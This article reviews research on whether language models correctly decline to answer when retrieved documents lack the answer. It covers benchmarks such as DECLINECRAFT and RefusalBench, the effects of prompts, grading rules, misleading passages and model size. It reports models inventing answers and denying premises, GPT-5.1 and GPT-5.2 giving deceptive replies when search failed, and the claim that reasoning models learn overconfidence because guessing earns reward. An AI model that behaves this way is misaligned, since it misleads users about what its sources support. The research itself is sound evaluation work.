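A model may know an answer from training even if the search finds nothing, so it is hard to be sure that it cannot answer a question. To address this, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, limited the search to the 2,642 pages of the wiki for the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025. They then generated 300 questions about features described on pages that appeared after that date. If a model's training also ended before that date, neither the retrieved passages nor what it learned in training contains the answer, so it should refuse under both the strict and the permissive standard.

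To write each question, a language model first read three random passages from the older pages and wrote a short scenario, such as a player on horseback preparing to jump a fence. A program then searched the newer pages for passages similar to the scenario and picked one of the top five at random. The model listed facts in that passage that the closest older passages lacked, and wrote a question about one of them. In the horseback example, it asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The wiki has covered this item only since July 2025, but the older pages describe leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so a search for the question returns near matches.

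A second model checked that the older pages did not answer any of the unanswerable questions, and the researchers reviewed all of these questions by hand. They discarded questions with words such as "new" or "recently", which would have suggested that the subject was added late. The same procedure produced 700 answerable questions from the older pages, so a model that refused every question would do badly.

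To test whether any model had seen the newer pages in training, Thakur and colleagues asked the 300 questions without retrieval and graded the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%. Its training data ended in June 2024, before any of those pages existed, so its correct answers were probably guesses based on older rules of the game. The other models scored no higher, which suggests that they hadn't learned the new material either. The researchers count a correct guess as a failure to refuse.

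Models can fail to refuse in at least two ways. One is to give a wrong answer, as Llama 3.3 70B did without retrieval when it replied that copper horse armour provides 8 points; the true figure is 4. The other is premise denial, a claim that the thing in the question does not exist. Qwen3 32B, given passages that did not mention copper horse armour, replied that it was not a recognised item and would therefore provide 0 points. The reply in the town example that short-term lets need no licence is the same mistake. Gemma 4 31B refused correctly, replying that the context did not contain the answer and listed only the four other kinds of horse armour.

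### The effect of one search and of several

Thirteen of the 27 models can run with or without thinking, the written reasoning that precedes an answer. Testing those models both ways gave 40 configurations. Each ran under three conditions: no retrieval, one search that returned five passages, and repeated search, in which the model judged whether its passages were sufficient and could request up to two more rounds. Every prompt included an instruction to refuse if the model lacked the answer. The averages were as follows.

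| | No retrieval | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable questions** | | | |
| Correct refusals | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Premise denials | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answers | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| **Answerable questions** | | | |
| Attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy score | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A single search more than tripled correct refusals, a statistically significant increase in 38 of the 40 configurations. Both kinds of failure became less common. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions, so they had not simply become more cautious.

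This result counts against the suggestion by Joren and colleagues that any context makes a model more likely to answer. The questions were unanswerable with or without passages, so if context generally raised confidence, adding passages should have reduced correct refusals. Instead, they rose. However, the prompt's wording also changed. With passages, it offered the model a sentence stating that the provided context did not contain the answer, while without passages the model had to say that it did not know. Models may be more likely to report that a document lacks the answer than to report that they don't know it.

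Further searching reversed part of the gain. Correct refusals fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. One question asked for the distinct archetypes of the Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off date. The creature has twelve archetypes, but without retrieval GPT-OSS 120B invented three. After one search, it correctly refused. After more searching, it found the page on a different creature, the Magma Cube, claimed it was sometimes called a Sulfur Cube, and described its three sizes.

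Thakur and colleagues cannot tell which part of repeated search makes models correctly refuse less often. The amount of text seems to matter, because retrieving ten passages instead of five in a single search lowered correct refusals from 56.8% to 51.7% for 11 models. Repeated search lowered them further, to 44.9%, but it also changed the queries and added a self-check that asked the model whether the context was sufficient, not whether it should answer at all.

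Models also refuse correctly less often when the question includes background detail. When the researchers removed the opening scenario from the questions, correct refusals across ten models rose from 50.9% to 57.4%. For most unanswerable questions, the search had returned a passage the scenario was based on, which covered a familiar subject but didn't help answer the question. The town's service could likewise be less likely to refuse correctly when a resident describes their flat and its tourist tax before asking about licences.

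Results differed widely between models. With one search, Qwen3-Next 80B refused only 13.0% of the unanswerable questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking refused 87.7%, but it attempted only 78.7% of the answerable ones. Gemma 4 31B refused nearly as many unanswerable questions, 83.3%, while attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones. Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with correct refusals.

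These figures may not hold for the most capable commercial systems. Because of cost, the researchers tested only smaller versions of the closed models from OpenAI and Google, such as GPT-5 mini (70.3%) and Gemini 3 Flash (71.3%), and none from Anthropic. The figures may also not hold for most document collections, which are less tidy than a game wiki. The model that labelled the replies belongs to the same family as the high-scoring Gemma 4 31B, though its labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of the 70 replies they checked.

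### Business documents and missing attachments

Refusal rates were lower in a test built from business use. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started from 491 real queries in the logs of working RAG systems, in fields including energy, medicine, law and finance. The team paired these with different kinds of flawed search results to make 983 cases. In 227 of them, the documents were on the right subject but did not contain enough evidence to answer the query. The team constructed some of these 227 cases because such gaps were rare in the logs.

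Of the 13 models Miao and colleagues tested on cases with a gap, Claude Opus 4.5 refused most often, at 42.7%, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct least often, at 6.6%. The researchers describe Qwen's other replies as hallucinations, though some of those unsupported answers could have been true. The scores cover only cases with a gap, so they do not measure how often the models refused answerable questions.

The complexity of the prompts may explain part of the difference from the Minecraft test. A typical request in this setting is to summarise revenue by region in a table, write "Data Unavailable" where figures are incomplete, and cite both reports if they conflict. When irrelevant documents were mixed in, the most compliant model followed 83.8% of individual instructions but followed all of them in only 26.8% of its replies. A model could easily miss an instruction to refuse among so many others. The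 researchers did not test this explanation by asking the same questions with a simpler prompt.

Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on model tests, show much better results on a simpler kind of missing information. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model was given 500 prompts that referred to an absent attachment or contained an unfilled placeholder, and it avoided inventing the missing material in 93.8% of cases. A news article, *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), gives a figure of 91.8% for Opus 4.7. A missing attachment is easier to notice than one fact missing from five passages on the right subject, so these results are weak evidence about RAG.

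### Refusing for the right reason

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) made unanswerable questions by adding defects to answerable questions or their context. The researchers began with 100 questions that came with a single Wikipedia passage and 100 that came with ten web passages. Leading models had answered all of these correctly, so a later failure would be due to the defect rather than the question's difficulty. The researchers devised 176 specific ways to make these changes, covering six kinds of defect.

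| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | The context gives revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks for a chief executive whom the context does not name |
| False premise | The question concerns a company's Mars division, and the context shows that there is none |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, and the context gives two people's salaries |
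| Not a factual question | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the context gives their dimensions |

Each alteration also has one of three intensities. At low intensity, the flaw is slight and the model should still answer correctly. At medium intensity, the model should refuse, and at high intensity, the flaw is severe, often a logical paradox. The low-intensity cases identify models that refuse too readily.

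Four language models wrote the altered cases, and the researchers kept a case only if all four approved it. This left 1,600 cases with a single passage and 1,506 with ten passages. A human expert then checked 180 cases from each set and approved 93.1% of the single-passage sample and 88.3% of the ten-passage sample. So some of the remaining errors are probably faults in the test.

When a case called for refusal, the model had to decline to answer and also give the correct code for the defect. For example, if the context lacked the chief executive's name and the model refused because it judged the question ambiguous, the refusal counted as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy with one passage, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% with ten. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest with ten passages, at 47.4%.

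These scores understate how often models notice that something is wrong. With one passage, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it named the defect with only 54.1% accuracy. The most common mistake across models was to report missing information when the defect was something else. A refusal with the wrong reason may send the town's resident looking for the wrong thing, but it is still far better than an invented authority.

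GPT-4o had a low rate of missed refusals, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions all contained a slight flaw, so the figure may overstate how often it would refuse a question with clean context. Across models, those that missed fewer refusals with a single passage tended to refuse more answerable questions, with a correlation of −0.78.

### Earlier measurements

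Researchers tested RAG systems for this behaviour before these benchmarks existed. *MARO* (2026), a paper on answering questions from Korean policy reports, credits the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB) with introducing the test under the name "negative rejection". RGB tests whether a system declines to answer when the retrieved documents lack the answer.

Joren and colleagues published the best-known figures from this earlier period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Refusals fell from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Much of this fall may be appropriate, because retrieval makes many questions answerable, although Joren and colleagues called it paradoxical.

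Gemini's 100% refusal rate comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. A model without up-to-date documents has good reason to refuse these questions. With retrieval, 77.4% of them had sufficient context, so a system that refused only the others would refuse 22.6%. If Gemini's 18.6% refusal rate comes from the same set, its refusals fell by about 81 percentage points, of which strict grounding would require about 77. The paper does not state which questions the Claude and GPT-4o figures come from, so the same calculation is not possible for them.

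The 115 questions whose contexts the researchers labelled by hand are a better guide. The context was insufficient for 52 questions, and the five models tested refused to answer between 50.0% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 73.1% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) of these. They gave wrong answers to between 15.4% (GPT-4o) and 40.4% (Gemini 1.5 Pro). When the context was sufficient, the models refused between 1.6% and 11.1% of the questions. With only 52 questions in the insufficient group, one reply changes a model's refusal rate by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

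When the context was insufficient, the strongest models still answered correctly 35 to 62% of the time on larger public datasets. Under strict grounding, all of these answers are missed refusals. The rate was only 8 to 23% on the hand-labelled questions, which the researchers chose to depend heavily on the context. A developer who tests a model on well-known facts will therefore find more harmless unsupported answers than one who tests it on local regulations.

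### Why rates from different tests are not comparable

The correct-refusal rates in the table below run from under 7% to over 93%, but a refusal does not mean the same thing in each test.

| Test | Why the answer is missing | What counts as a correct refusal | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues, one search | The game added the feature later | Admitting the gap without denying that the feature exists | 13.0–87.7% |
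| Miao and colleagues | Related documents lack the evidence | Declining to answer | 6.6–42.7% |
| Muhamed and colleagues, one passage | Any of six defects | Declining and naming the right defect | Up to 73.0% |
| Muhamed and colleagues, ten passages | Any of six defects | Declining and naming the right defect | Up to 47.4% |
| Joren and colleagues, hand-labelled set | The context is insufficient | Declining to answer | 50.0–73.1% |
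| Anthropic's system cards | An attachment or detail is absent | Not inventing the missing material | 91.8–93.8% |

The prompt alone can greatly change how often models refuse. Thakur and colleagues used the RefusalBench prompt, which restricts answers to the context, on a sample of their Minecraft questions with one retrieved passage each. The models refused 93 to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33 to 78% of the answerable ones. Under the researchers' own prompt, which also allows knowledge from training, the models refused 5 to 19% of the answerable questions. The search had found the right passage for only 46% of the answerable questions, so many of the refusals under the RefusalBench prompt were correct given its restriction.

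An instruction about missing evidence does not always have such a large effect. Miao and colleagues compared refusals in gap cases with and without rules for handling evidence in the prompt, and found a statistically significant difference for only 2 of the 13 models. They did not assign the rules at random, so the two groups of questions may have differed in other ways.

The choice of grading rule can reverse a comparison between models. Thakur and colleagues chose a strict rule, which does not count denying a question's premise as a refusal. Under that rule, Cohere's Command A correctly refused 69.7% of the unanswerable questions after one search, and the Qwen3.5 family averaged 35.1%. If premise denials also counted, the figures would be 72.0% and 73.9%. This more lenient rule would also make newer models look better than older ones, although there is no significant trend under the strict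 rule. Without retrieval, thinking lowered correct refusals by 14 percentage points on average under the strict rule, mostly by turning them into premise denials, but raised them by 1.9 points under the lenient rule.

The strict rule suits a system whose documents may be out of date, since a user who is told that something does not exist has no reason to look elsewhere. It would be the wrong rule for the false-premise questions in RefusalBench, where the context contradicts the question and so supports the reply that the company has no Mars division. In the Minecraft test, the same kind of reply is a mistake because the context just does not mention copper horse armour.

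Graders also have to decide how to count mixed replies. *MARO* notes that most benchmarks treat refusal as yes or no, although models sometimes decline and then answer anyway. Thakur and colleagues count such a reply as an answer. A grader who looked only for a phrase such as "the context does not contain the answer" would count it as a refusal, even if the next sentence cited an invented regulation.

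The kind of unanswerable question can matter more than the choice of model. Muhamed and colleagues found that all models handled missing information fairly well, but nearly all failed on questions at the wrong level of detail, so an overall score depends on the mix of defects tested. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, three small models with an instruction to refuse answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but between 13.6% and 74.3% when a passage supported a wrong answer. A false passage can still be sufficient context, so a model that repeats it has not necessarily failed to refuse when it should have.

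## Does it matter whether the search returns nothing, unrelated text or a near match?

A search can fail by returning nothing, unrelated text, a near match, part of the answer, or a passage that states a wrong answer. When the context contains some text, models tend to refuse less often the more that text resembles an answer. When it contains none, results vary widely. In one OpenAI test, one model still answered almost nine times in ten, and a later model about one time in ten.

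### Nothing at all

The town's service would have an empty context if a minimum score removed every passage or if the search program failed. OpenAI tested a similar gap by deleting every image from the prompts in CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), its model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The company suggests that reasoning models may learn this overconfidence because it can earn a high reward in training. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about tests that reward guessing.

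Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported higher rates for two newer models, with separate results for prompts with strict and lenient formatting rules. GPT-5.1 attempted an answer about 34% of the time in both groups. GPT-5.2 did so 54% of the time with lenient rules and 88.8% with strict ones, such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritised the formatting instruction over refusal. That explains only part of the increase, since the rate also rose by 20 percentage points where the format left room to mention the missing image. Still, a RAG template that requires an agency name and a regulation number, with no way to leave them blank, may encourage the same behaviour.

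In another test from the same document, questions required web browsing, but every call to the browsing tool returned an error. GPT-5.1 gave deceptive replies 9.4% of the time and GPT-5.2 9.1%. The model that usually answered questions about deleted images seldom replied as if a broken search had worked. This may be because the prompt contains an error message when a search fails but no sign that an image was deleted. The two tests use different questions, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

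*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compares three commercial RAG products: OpenAI's file search running GPT-5.4, Google's File Search running Gemini 3 Flash, and CustomGPT.ai running Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, so they have a stake in the result. They loaded the same 1,000 web documents into each product, one for each of 1,000 factual questions, and asked every question three times. Three language models from different companies graded the answers without knowing which product each came from.

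The documents contained the answer to 982 of the questions. CustomGPT.ai refused 289 times on these questions, and 258 of those refusals (89%) had no citations. The researchers infer that the product refuses when its search finds nothing. If so, the refusals were correct given the search results, but they were false refusals for the service as a whole because the documents contained the answers.

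However, the product reports citations for each answer, and a refusal may have none because it makes no claim that needs a source. In pilot runs, where the team did inspect the retrieved passages, the passages contained the answer in about a third of the product's failures. The 89% figure therefore suggests but does not establish that an empty search caused the refusals.

On the same 982 questions, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's 64 wrong answers and all 70 of Gemini's came with sources attached, so a user of either product cannot take an attached source as a sign that the answer is right. The figures do not show that passages cause errors, because Gemini's search attached passages to practically every request, including those Gemini answered correctly.

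### Unrelated text

There is less evidence about unrelated text, partly because search engines are built to avoid returning it. The closest comparison is in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models search too much, using 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future, some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the American state).

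Six models answered these questions with four collections to search. They refused 50.2% of the unanswerable questions when searching an up-to-date Wikipedia, 47.9% with a 2018 version, 46.5% with the live web, and 50.1% with C5, a noisy collection of web text with Wikipedia removed. Xie and colleagues suggest that consistently poor results may help a model recognise that a question has no answer.

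Their figures support this only weakly. The noisy collection did no better than current Wikipedia, and without any search the same six models refused about 52% of the questions. Poor search results also made the models search more, which raised the computation per correct reply to 3.6 times the amount with Wikipedia.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* cites a similar, earlier result by Wen, Howe and Wang, who found in 2024 that replacing the correct passage with irrelevant material sometimes made models refuse more often. Unrelated text contains no name or number of the right kind for the model to copy, which may be why it does less harm than a near match.

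### A near match

When Do Rosario and colleagues checked their document collection, they found that it lacked the answers to 18 questions. The page collected for each of these questions did not state the required fact. They had not created these gaps deliberately, but they kept them as a test. Since each page had been chosen for its question, the search probably returned near matches.

With three attempts per question, each product had 54 chances to refuse. Gemini answered 53 times (98.1%), OpenAI's product 12 times (22.2%) and CustomGPT.ai nine times (16.7%). Of Gemini's 53 answers, 20 were wrong and 33 were correct, which the permissive standard would accept. The questions were about public facts, and Do Rosario and colleagues expect more invented answers with private documents, which they did not test.

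The authors' stake in the result is less worrying for two reasons. First, the test conditions favoured CustomGPT.ai's competitors. The OpenAI and Google products received an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai did not, because its platform does not accept such a message with each request. Second, CustomGPT.ai came last of the three on the study's main score, and OpenAI's product came first. That score gives one point for a correct answer, deducts four for a wrong one, and treats any answer to the 18 questions as wrong.

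CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI's product differ by only one question (three against four out of 18), which is too little to show a real difference. Gemini's rate is too far from theirs to be explained by chance. The researchers attribute Gemini's rate to its policy of answering regardless of what the search returns, but the three products also differ in model, search method and prompt, and the study did not vary these one at a time.

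Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of near matches in *LIT-RAGBench*. They wrote questions in Japanese about invented companies, people and products, so that no model could know the answers from training. For 54 of the refusal questions, they removed the documents that held the answer and left others that shared keywords with the question. Six more refusal questions had contradictory or incomplete documents. They prompted the models to say so if they could not answer.

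Refusal scores ranged from 60.0% for Llama 3.1 8B in Japanese to 96.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 in English. All 15 models scored higher on the English translation of the questions and documents than on the Japanese original, Llama by 23 percentage points. A refusal rate measured in English may therefore overstate how often a model will refuse in another language. Claude scored highest but also refused 14.8% of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37.0% in English.

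In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, three small models (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) almost always refused to answer from near matches when the prompt told them to refuse if the context was insufficient. The near matches were the five highest-ranked passages that did not contain the answer. Even the best model did clearly worse in the Minecraft test by Thakur and colleagues.

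The form of the reply may account for some of this difference. Every reply in the small-model study had to fill in a fixed set of fields, starting with a choice between "answer" and "abstain", so the model could refuse without departing from the usual form of an answer. An integer-only reply has the opposite effect. The small models were also told to use only the context, while Thakur and colleagues allowed knowledge from training, and neither team tested the reply format by itself.

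### Part of the answer

A search might find the agency that the town's resident asked about but not the regulation. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scored models' responses to each part of such questions separately. The pilot used five three-part questions on subjects such as UK immigration, university admission and software. For each question, Mohammadi wrote six versions of the reference text, which covered one, two or all three parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each responded five times to each of the 30 combinations of question and text.

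Some of the texts make a false inference easy. One question is whether a visa applicant must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the applicant's family is covered. One version of the text covers payment and family but not what the payment buys. It states that dependants have the same entitlement as the main visa holder, so "healthcare is free for all of you" seems to follow, although the text never says healthcare is free for anyone.

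When the prompt only introduced the text as reference material, Haiku made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, and Llama did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added a sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover a part. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. Llama also began to leave out 7% of the parts it could have answered, while Haiku left out none.

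So the models were able to leave gaps unfilled when told to, at least with short, tidy texts. This result is more encouraging than those from tests with full search results, but it is based on 30 cases that one person wrote.

Most of the remaining errors overstated what the text said. "Most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5", and a passage saying that many job sites prohibit bots became a flat "No". Such errors are hard to count. Haiku, as judge, found unsupported additions in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, judging the same replies, found them in 17% and 19%. In the last hand check, Mohammadi disagreed with each judge on roughly a third of 30 parts and, on rereading, sided with the judge in some of those cases. An overstatement is harder to catch than an invented agency because a user who follows the citation will find a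 real passage on the right point.

A document cut off in the middle can also supply part of an answer. Itai and colleagues included questions whose documents broke off at the edge of a chunk. Most models correctly refused to answer these, but they often invented a reply when the question was ambiguous and general knowledge seemed enough to answer it. For example, if the town's search returned a chunk that ended "Owners of short-term lets must register with", a model could finish the sentence with "the town council", which is plausible for most towns but wrong for this one. The benchmark has only three cut-off questions in each language, so the result suggests that this type of question is a risk but can't be used to estimate how often the error happens.

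### A misleading passage

The hardest case is a passage that gives a clear but false answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* compares it with other cases under its four matched conditions. Half of its 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require two linked facts. The five passages in each context were as follows:

- **Supportive:** all five slots held passages with the answer, repeated where necessary.
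- **Degraded:** three slots held such passages and two held near matches.
- **Missing:** all five were near matches.
- **Misleading:** one passage supported a wrong answer and four were near matches.

A program made the misleading passages by replacing the correct answer with something of the same type. For a question about who sang a song, it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the passage unchanged. This worked cleanly for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

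The study tested five policies for when to refuse. The first three only change the prompt. The other two also put the question to the model without any passages and use its answer from memory as a check. The table shows the share of questions answered, averaged over the three models and two datasets. An ideal system would answer every question in the first two columns and none in the last two.

| Policy | Supportive | Degraded | Missing | Misleading |
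|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the context | 91.7% | 91.4% | 6.2% | 58.2% |
| Also refuse if the context is insufficient | 79.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Also reason step by step about sufficiency | 78.5% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 37.8% |
| Also refuse if the answer from memory differs | 33.4% | 32.9% | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| Also refuse if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 54.7% | 41.3% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

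When the models answered misleading questions despite being explicitly told to refuse, 63% of their answers repeated the planted name or number and only 3% were correct. Step-by-step reasoning hardly helped.

The prompts failed because they told the model to check whether the context contained enough information, which it did, but not whether that information was true. The four other passages did not contradict it either. The study still counts any answer as a failure to refuse, because it tests whether models notice unreliable text.

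Averaged over all policies, the models refused 81.7% of the misleading HotpotQA questions and 52.4% of those from Natural Questions. The paper hypothesizes that the models refused more often on HotpotQA because a swapped name there often breaks the link between two facts, leaving a visible inconsistency, whereas in a simple question Australia is as believable a winner of a cricket final as Pakistan.

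Checking against memory caught most of the false passages but also rejected many correct answers. Refusing whenever the model's answer from memory differed from its answer from the passages rejected about half of the questions it had answered correctly from supportive passages. Using a separate model to test each passage for contradictions rejected 31%. Neither check works if the model's memory is empty or wrong. Phi refused 95% of the HotpotQA questions when it had no passages, so there was usually nothing to compare. When memory and the false passage gave the same wrong answer, the contradiction test missed it. All three models are small, and larger ones may have memorized enough to do better.

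### When the model searches again

A model that can search repeatedly may move between these cases, for instance from an empty result to a misleading one. Repeated searching reduced correct refusals in the Minecraft test, and Xie and colleagues found the same pattern when they let OpenAI's o4-mini run up to 19 searches per question. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven, but it refused fewer and fewer unanswerable questions as the limit rose.

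Xie and colleagues report that, across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the refusal rate on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose refusal rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The rate fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average for the other eight, though it rose by half a point for one of them, Kimi-K2.

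The Minecraft test seems to contradict this, because the first search more than tripled correct refusals. The difference is probably due to the kind of question. A model can identify a question about who will win a future election as unanswerable from its wording alone, so search results can only distract it. A question about copper horse armour looks ordinary, and only a search can show that the documents don't cover it. The resident's question about licences is like the second, so the town's service should benefit from searching once, but not necessarily from searching again.

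Earlier questions in a conversation also affect whether a model refuses. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of up to nine turns that ended with the same unanswerable questions. As the conversations grew longer, the model refused the last question less often if the earlier ones were answerable, while its refusals held steady or rose slightly if they were unanswerable. Most benchmarks use a fresh session for each question, so they would not detect this effect.

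To explain why searching can discourage refusal, the researchers sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none, for example by expressing uncertainty or contradicting the premise. Six models refused 16 to 20% of the unanswerable questions when every sorted document seemed to support an answer, and 89 to 99% when every one indicated there was none. The researchers did not assign documents to questions, so some of this difference may arise because some questions were easier.

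Documents indicating that a question has no answer made up only 13 to 22% of what the searches returned for unanswerable questions, because people mostly write down what is known. Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question stating that it had no answer. The average refusal rate rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, possibly because the search ranked the new documents too low for them to reach the models.

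## Do larger models refuse more reliably?

A model that answers from retrieved passages has to find the answer when a passage contains it and notice when none does. Larger models, meaning those with more parameters (the values a model learns in training), are usually better at finding answers, but only in some model families are they also better at noticing when the answer is missing. If the town gave its help service a larger model, residents could expect better answers from the leaflets, but not necessarily fewer invented authorities.

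Both patterns appear in the Minecraft test, where Thakur and colleagues compared 20 models of known size. With one search, larger models scored higher on answerable questions, with a rank correlation of 0.60 (1 would mean that every larger model beat every smaller one, and 0 that size made no difference). The correlation between size and correct refusals was −0.24, which could easily be chance. But the test could have missed a moderate effect, because with only 20 models a correlation has to reach about 0.45 in either direction to be statistically significant.

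The result also depends on how size is measured. Some of these models use only part of their parameters for each token. When Thakur and colleagues counted only the parameters in use, the correlation between size and correct refusals went from negative to positive (0.21) but was still not significant.

### How well small models use a passage

Larger models also store more facts from training, so a higher score on answerable questions does not prove that they use the supplied passages better. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tried to separate recall from the use of passages. He asked each model 1,000 questions without any passages. For the questions a model did not answer correctly, he then supplied a passage that contained the words of the correct answer. A model with 360 million parameters gave none of the expected answers, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models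 gave 10.0% of them at 1.5 billion parameters, 12.8% at 3 billion and 14.6% at 7 billion.

The scores rise with size but are very low, partly because strict marking counted a correct answer inside a longer sentence as wrong. Counting such replies as correct would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score to about 21%.

The passages may be a bigger problem. Pandey drew them from a 2% sample of English Wikipedia, and a program found a passage containing the answer's words for 756 of the 1,000 questions. Yet his best search method placed such a passage in its top five for only 28% of the questions from Natural Questions and 21% of those from HotpotQA. Many of the 756 passages therefore probably mention the answer without answering the question, just as a passage about Danish football could mention Denmark without saying that Jutland is there. Pandey acknowledges that this can happen. Dropping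 the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed his results by at most one percentage point, but that is little reassurance if far more than 15% have this problem.

This matters for refusal because Pandey counts every refusal here as a failure, and if the passages were often insufficient, some of those refusals were correct. Refusals made up 20% of failures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 7% for the 3-billion model and 24% for the 7-billion model. Pandey attributes the lack of a steady trend with size to differences in how Alibaba instruction-tuned each version.

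The results for his largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, cannot be compared directly with those for the other four, because he tested it on only 200 questions, with ordinary search results instead of selected passages, and at full numerical precision, while the others ran in compressed form. Its accuracy fell from 24.0% without retrieval to between 16.5% and 17.5% with it.

### RefusalBench by size

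Unlike Pandey, Muhamed and colleagues tested questions that had no answer, using three older model families on the single-passage part of RefusalBench. In the OLMo-2 family, refusal accuracy rose with each increase in size, from 5.1% at 1 billion parameters to 19.3% at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 3.1 times as high as the 8-billion version. All seven sizes of Qwen 1.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, stayed below 17%.

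Muhamed and colleagues write in their abstract that "neither scale nor extended reasoning improves performance". That overstates these results, since two of the three families improved. In their discussion, they make the more defensible claim that scale alone will not solve the problem. Even the largest OLMo-2 model failed in about four out of five cases that called for a refusal.

Accuracy on the answerable questions changed differently with model size. Qwen 1.5 rose from 13.0% with 4 billion parameters to 56.1% with 7 billion, OLMo-2 peaked at 7 billion, and Llama 3.1 fell slightly between 8 and 70 billion. The larger Llama may have been more cautious rather than worse at reading. RefusalBench's answerable questions all contain a slight flaw, so a model that became more cautious in general would do better on refusals and worse on answers. The published false refusal rates cover only the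 leading models, so they cannot show whether this happened to Llama.

The low scores may also reflect the required form of refusal. The prompt lists seven refusal codes, gives an order of precedence for cases that fit more than one, and requires the model to reply with only the code. A small model might correctly decline to answer when something is missing, but give the wrong code or use ordinary words.

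The six kinds of defect are about equally common in the single-passage test, so a model that replied "missing information" to every question would refuse every time it should, but its refusal accuracy would be only about 17% (one in six). Qwen 1.5's scores could therefore come from a model that almost never refuses or from one that nearly always refuses but gives the wrong reason. The gains in OLMo-2 and Llama could likewise come partly from better labelling of defects. Muhamed and colleagues separate noticing a defect from naming it only for the leading models, so their results do not show how often the small models refused but gave the wrong code.

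### The same Llama models on a different test

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two Llama 3.1 models and a third with 405 billion parameters. Averaged over 20 datasets, the models withheld a definite answer on about the same share of unanswerable questions, whatever their size. Since two of the models are the same, the contrast with RefusalBench must come largely from differences between the tests.

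AbstentionBench requires no refusal code. Another language model reads each reply and accepts anything that avoids a direct answer, including a caveat, a request for clarification or an answer to only part of the question. A small model that declines in its own words gets full credit, which would narrow any gap between small and large models that was due to labelling. The main test also measures whether models abstain unprompted, while RefusalBench tells them to refuse. A larger model may follow that instruction better without being more likely to refuse unprompted.

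The average also covers very different questions, including moral dilemmas, mathematics problems with missing facts and questions about recent events. Many come with no passage. Opposite trends can cancel out in such an average, and Kirichenko and colleagues found signs of this. More accurate models refused more often on mathematics problems with missing facts, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training.

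One possible explanation is that greater ability can make refusal both more and less likely. A model that follows an argument better is more likely to detect a missing step, but if it has also memorized more, it has more outdated or half-relevant facts from which to build an answer. Both effects could occur in the town's service if a larger model read the leaflets more carefully but had also memorized more regulations from other towns.

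Neither benchmark cleanly measures how size affects a model's ability to notice a gap in retrieved text. RefusalBench is closer to RAG because every question has a context, but its score combines noticing a gap with labelling it. AbstentionBench avoids that problem but mostly tests other situations. Its automatic judge was also right on only 88% of human-labelled replies, which could hide small differences between models.

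### Very small models

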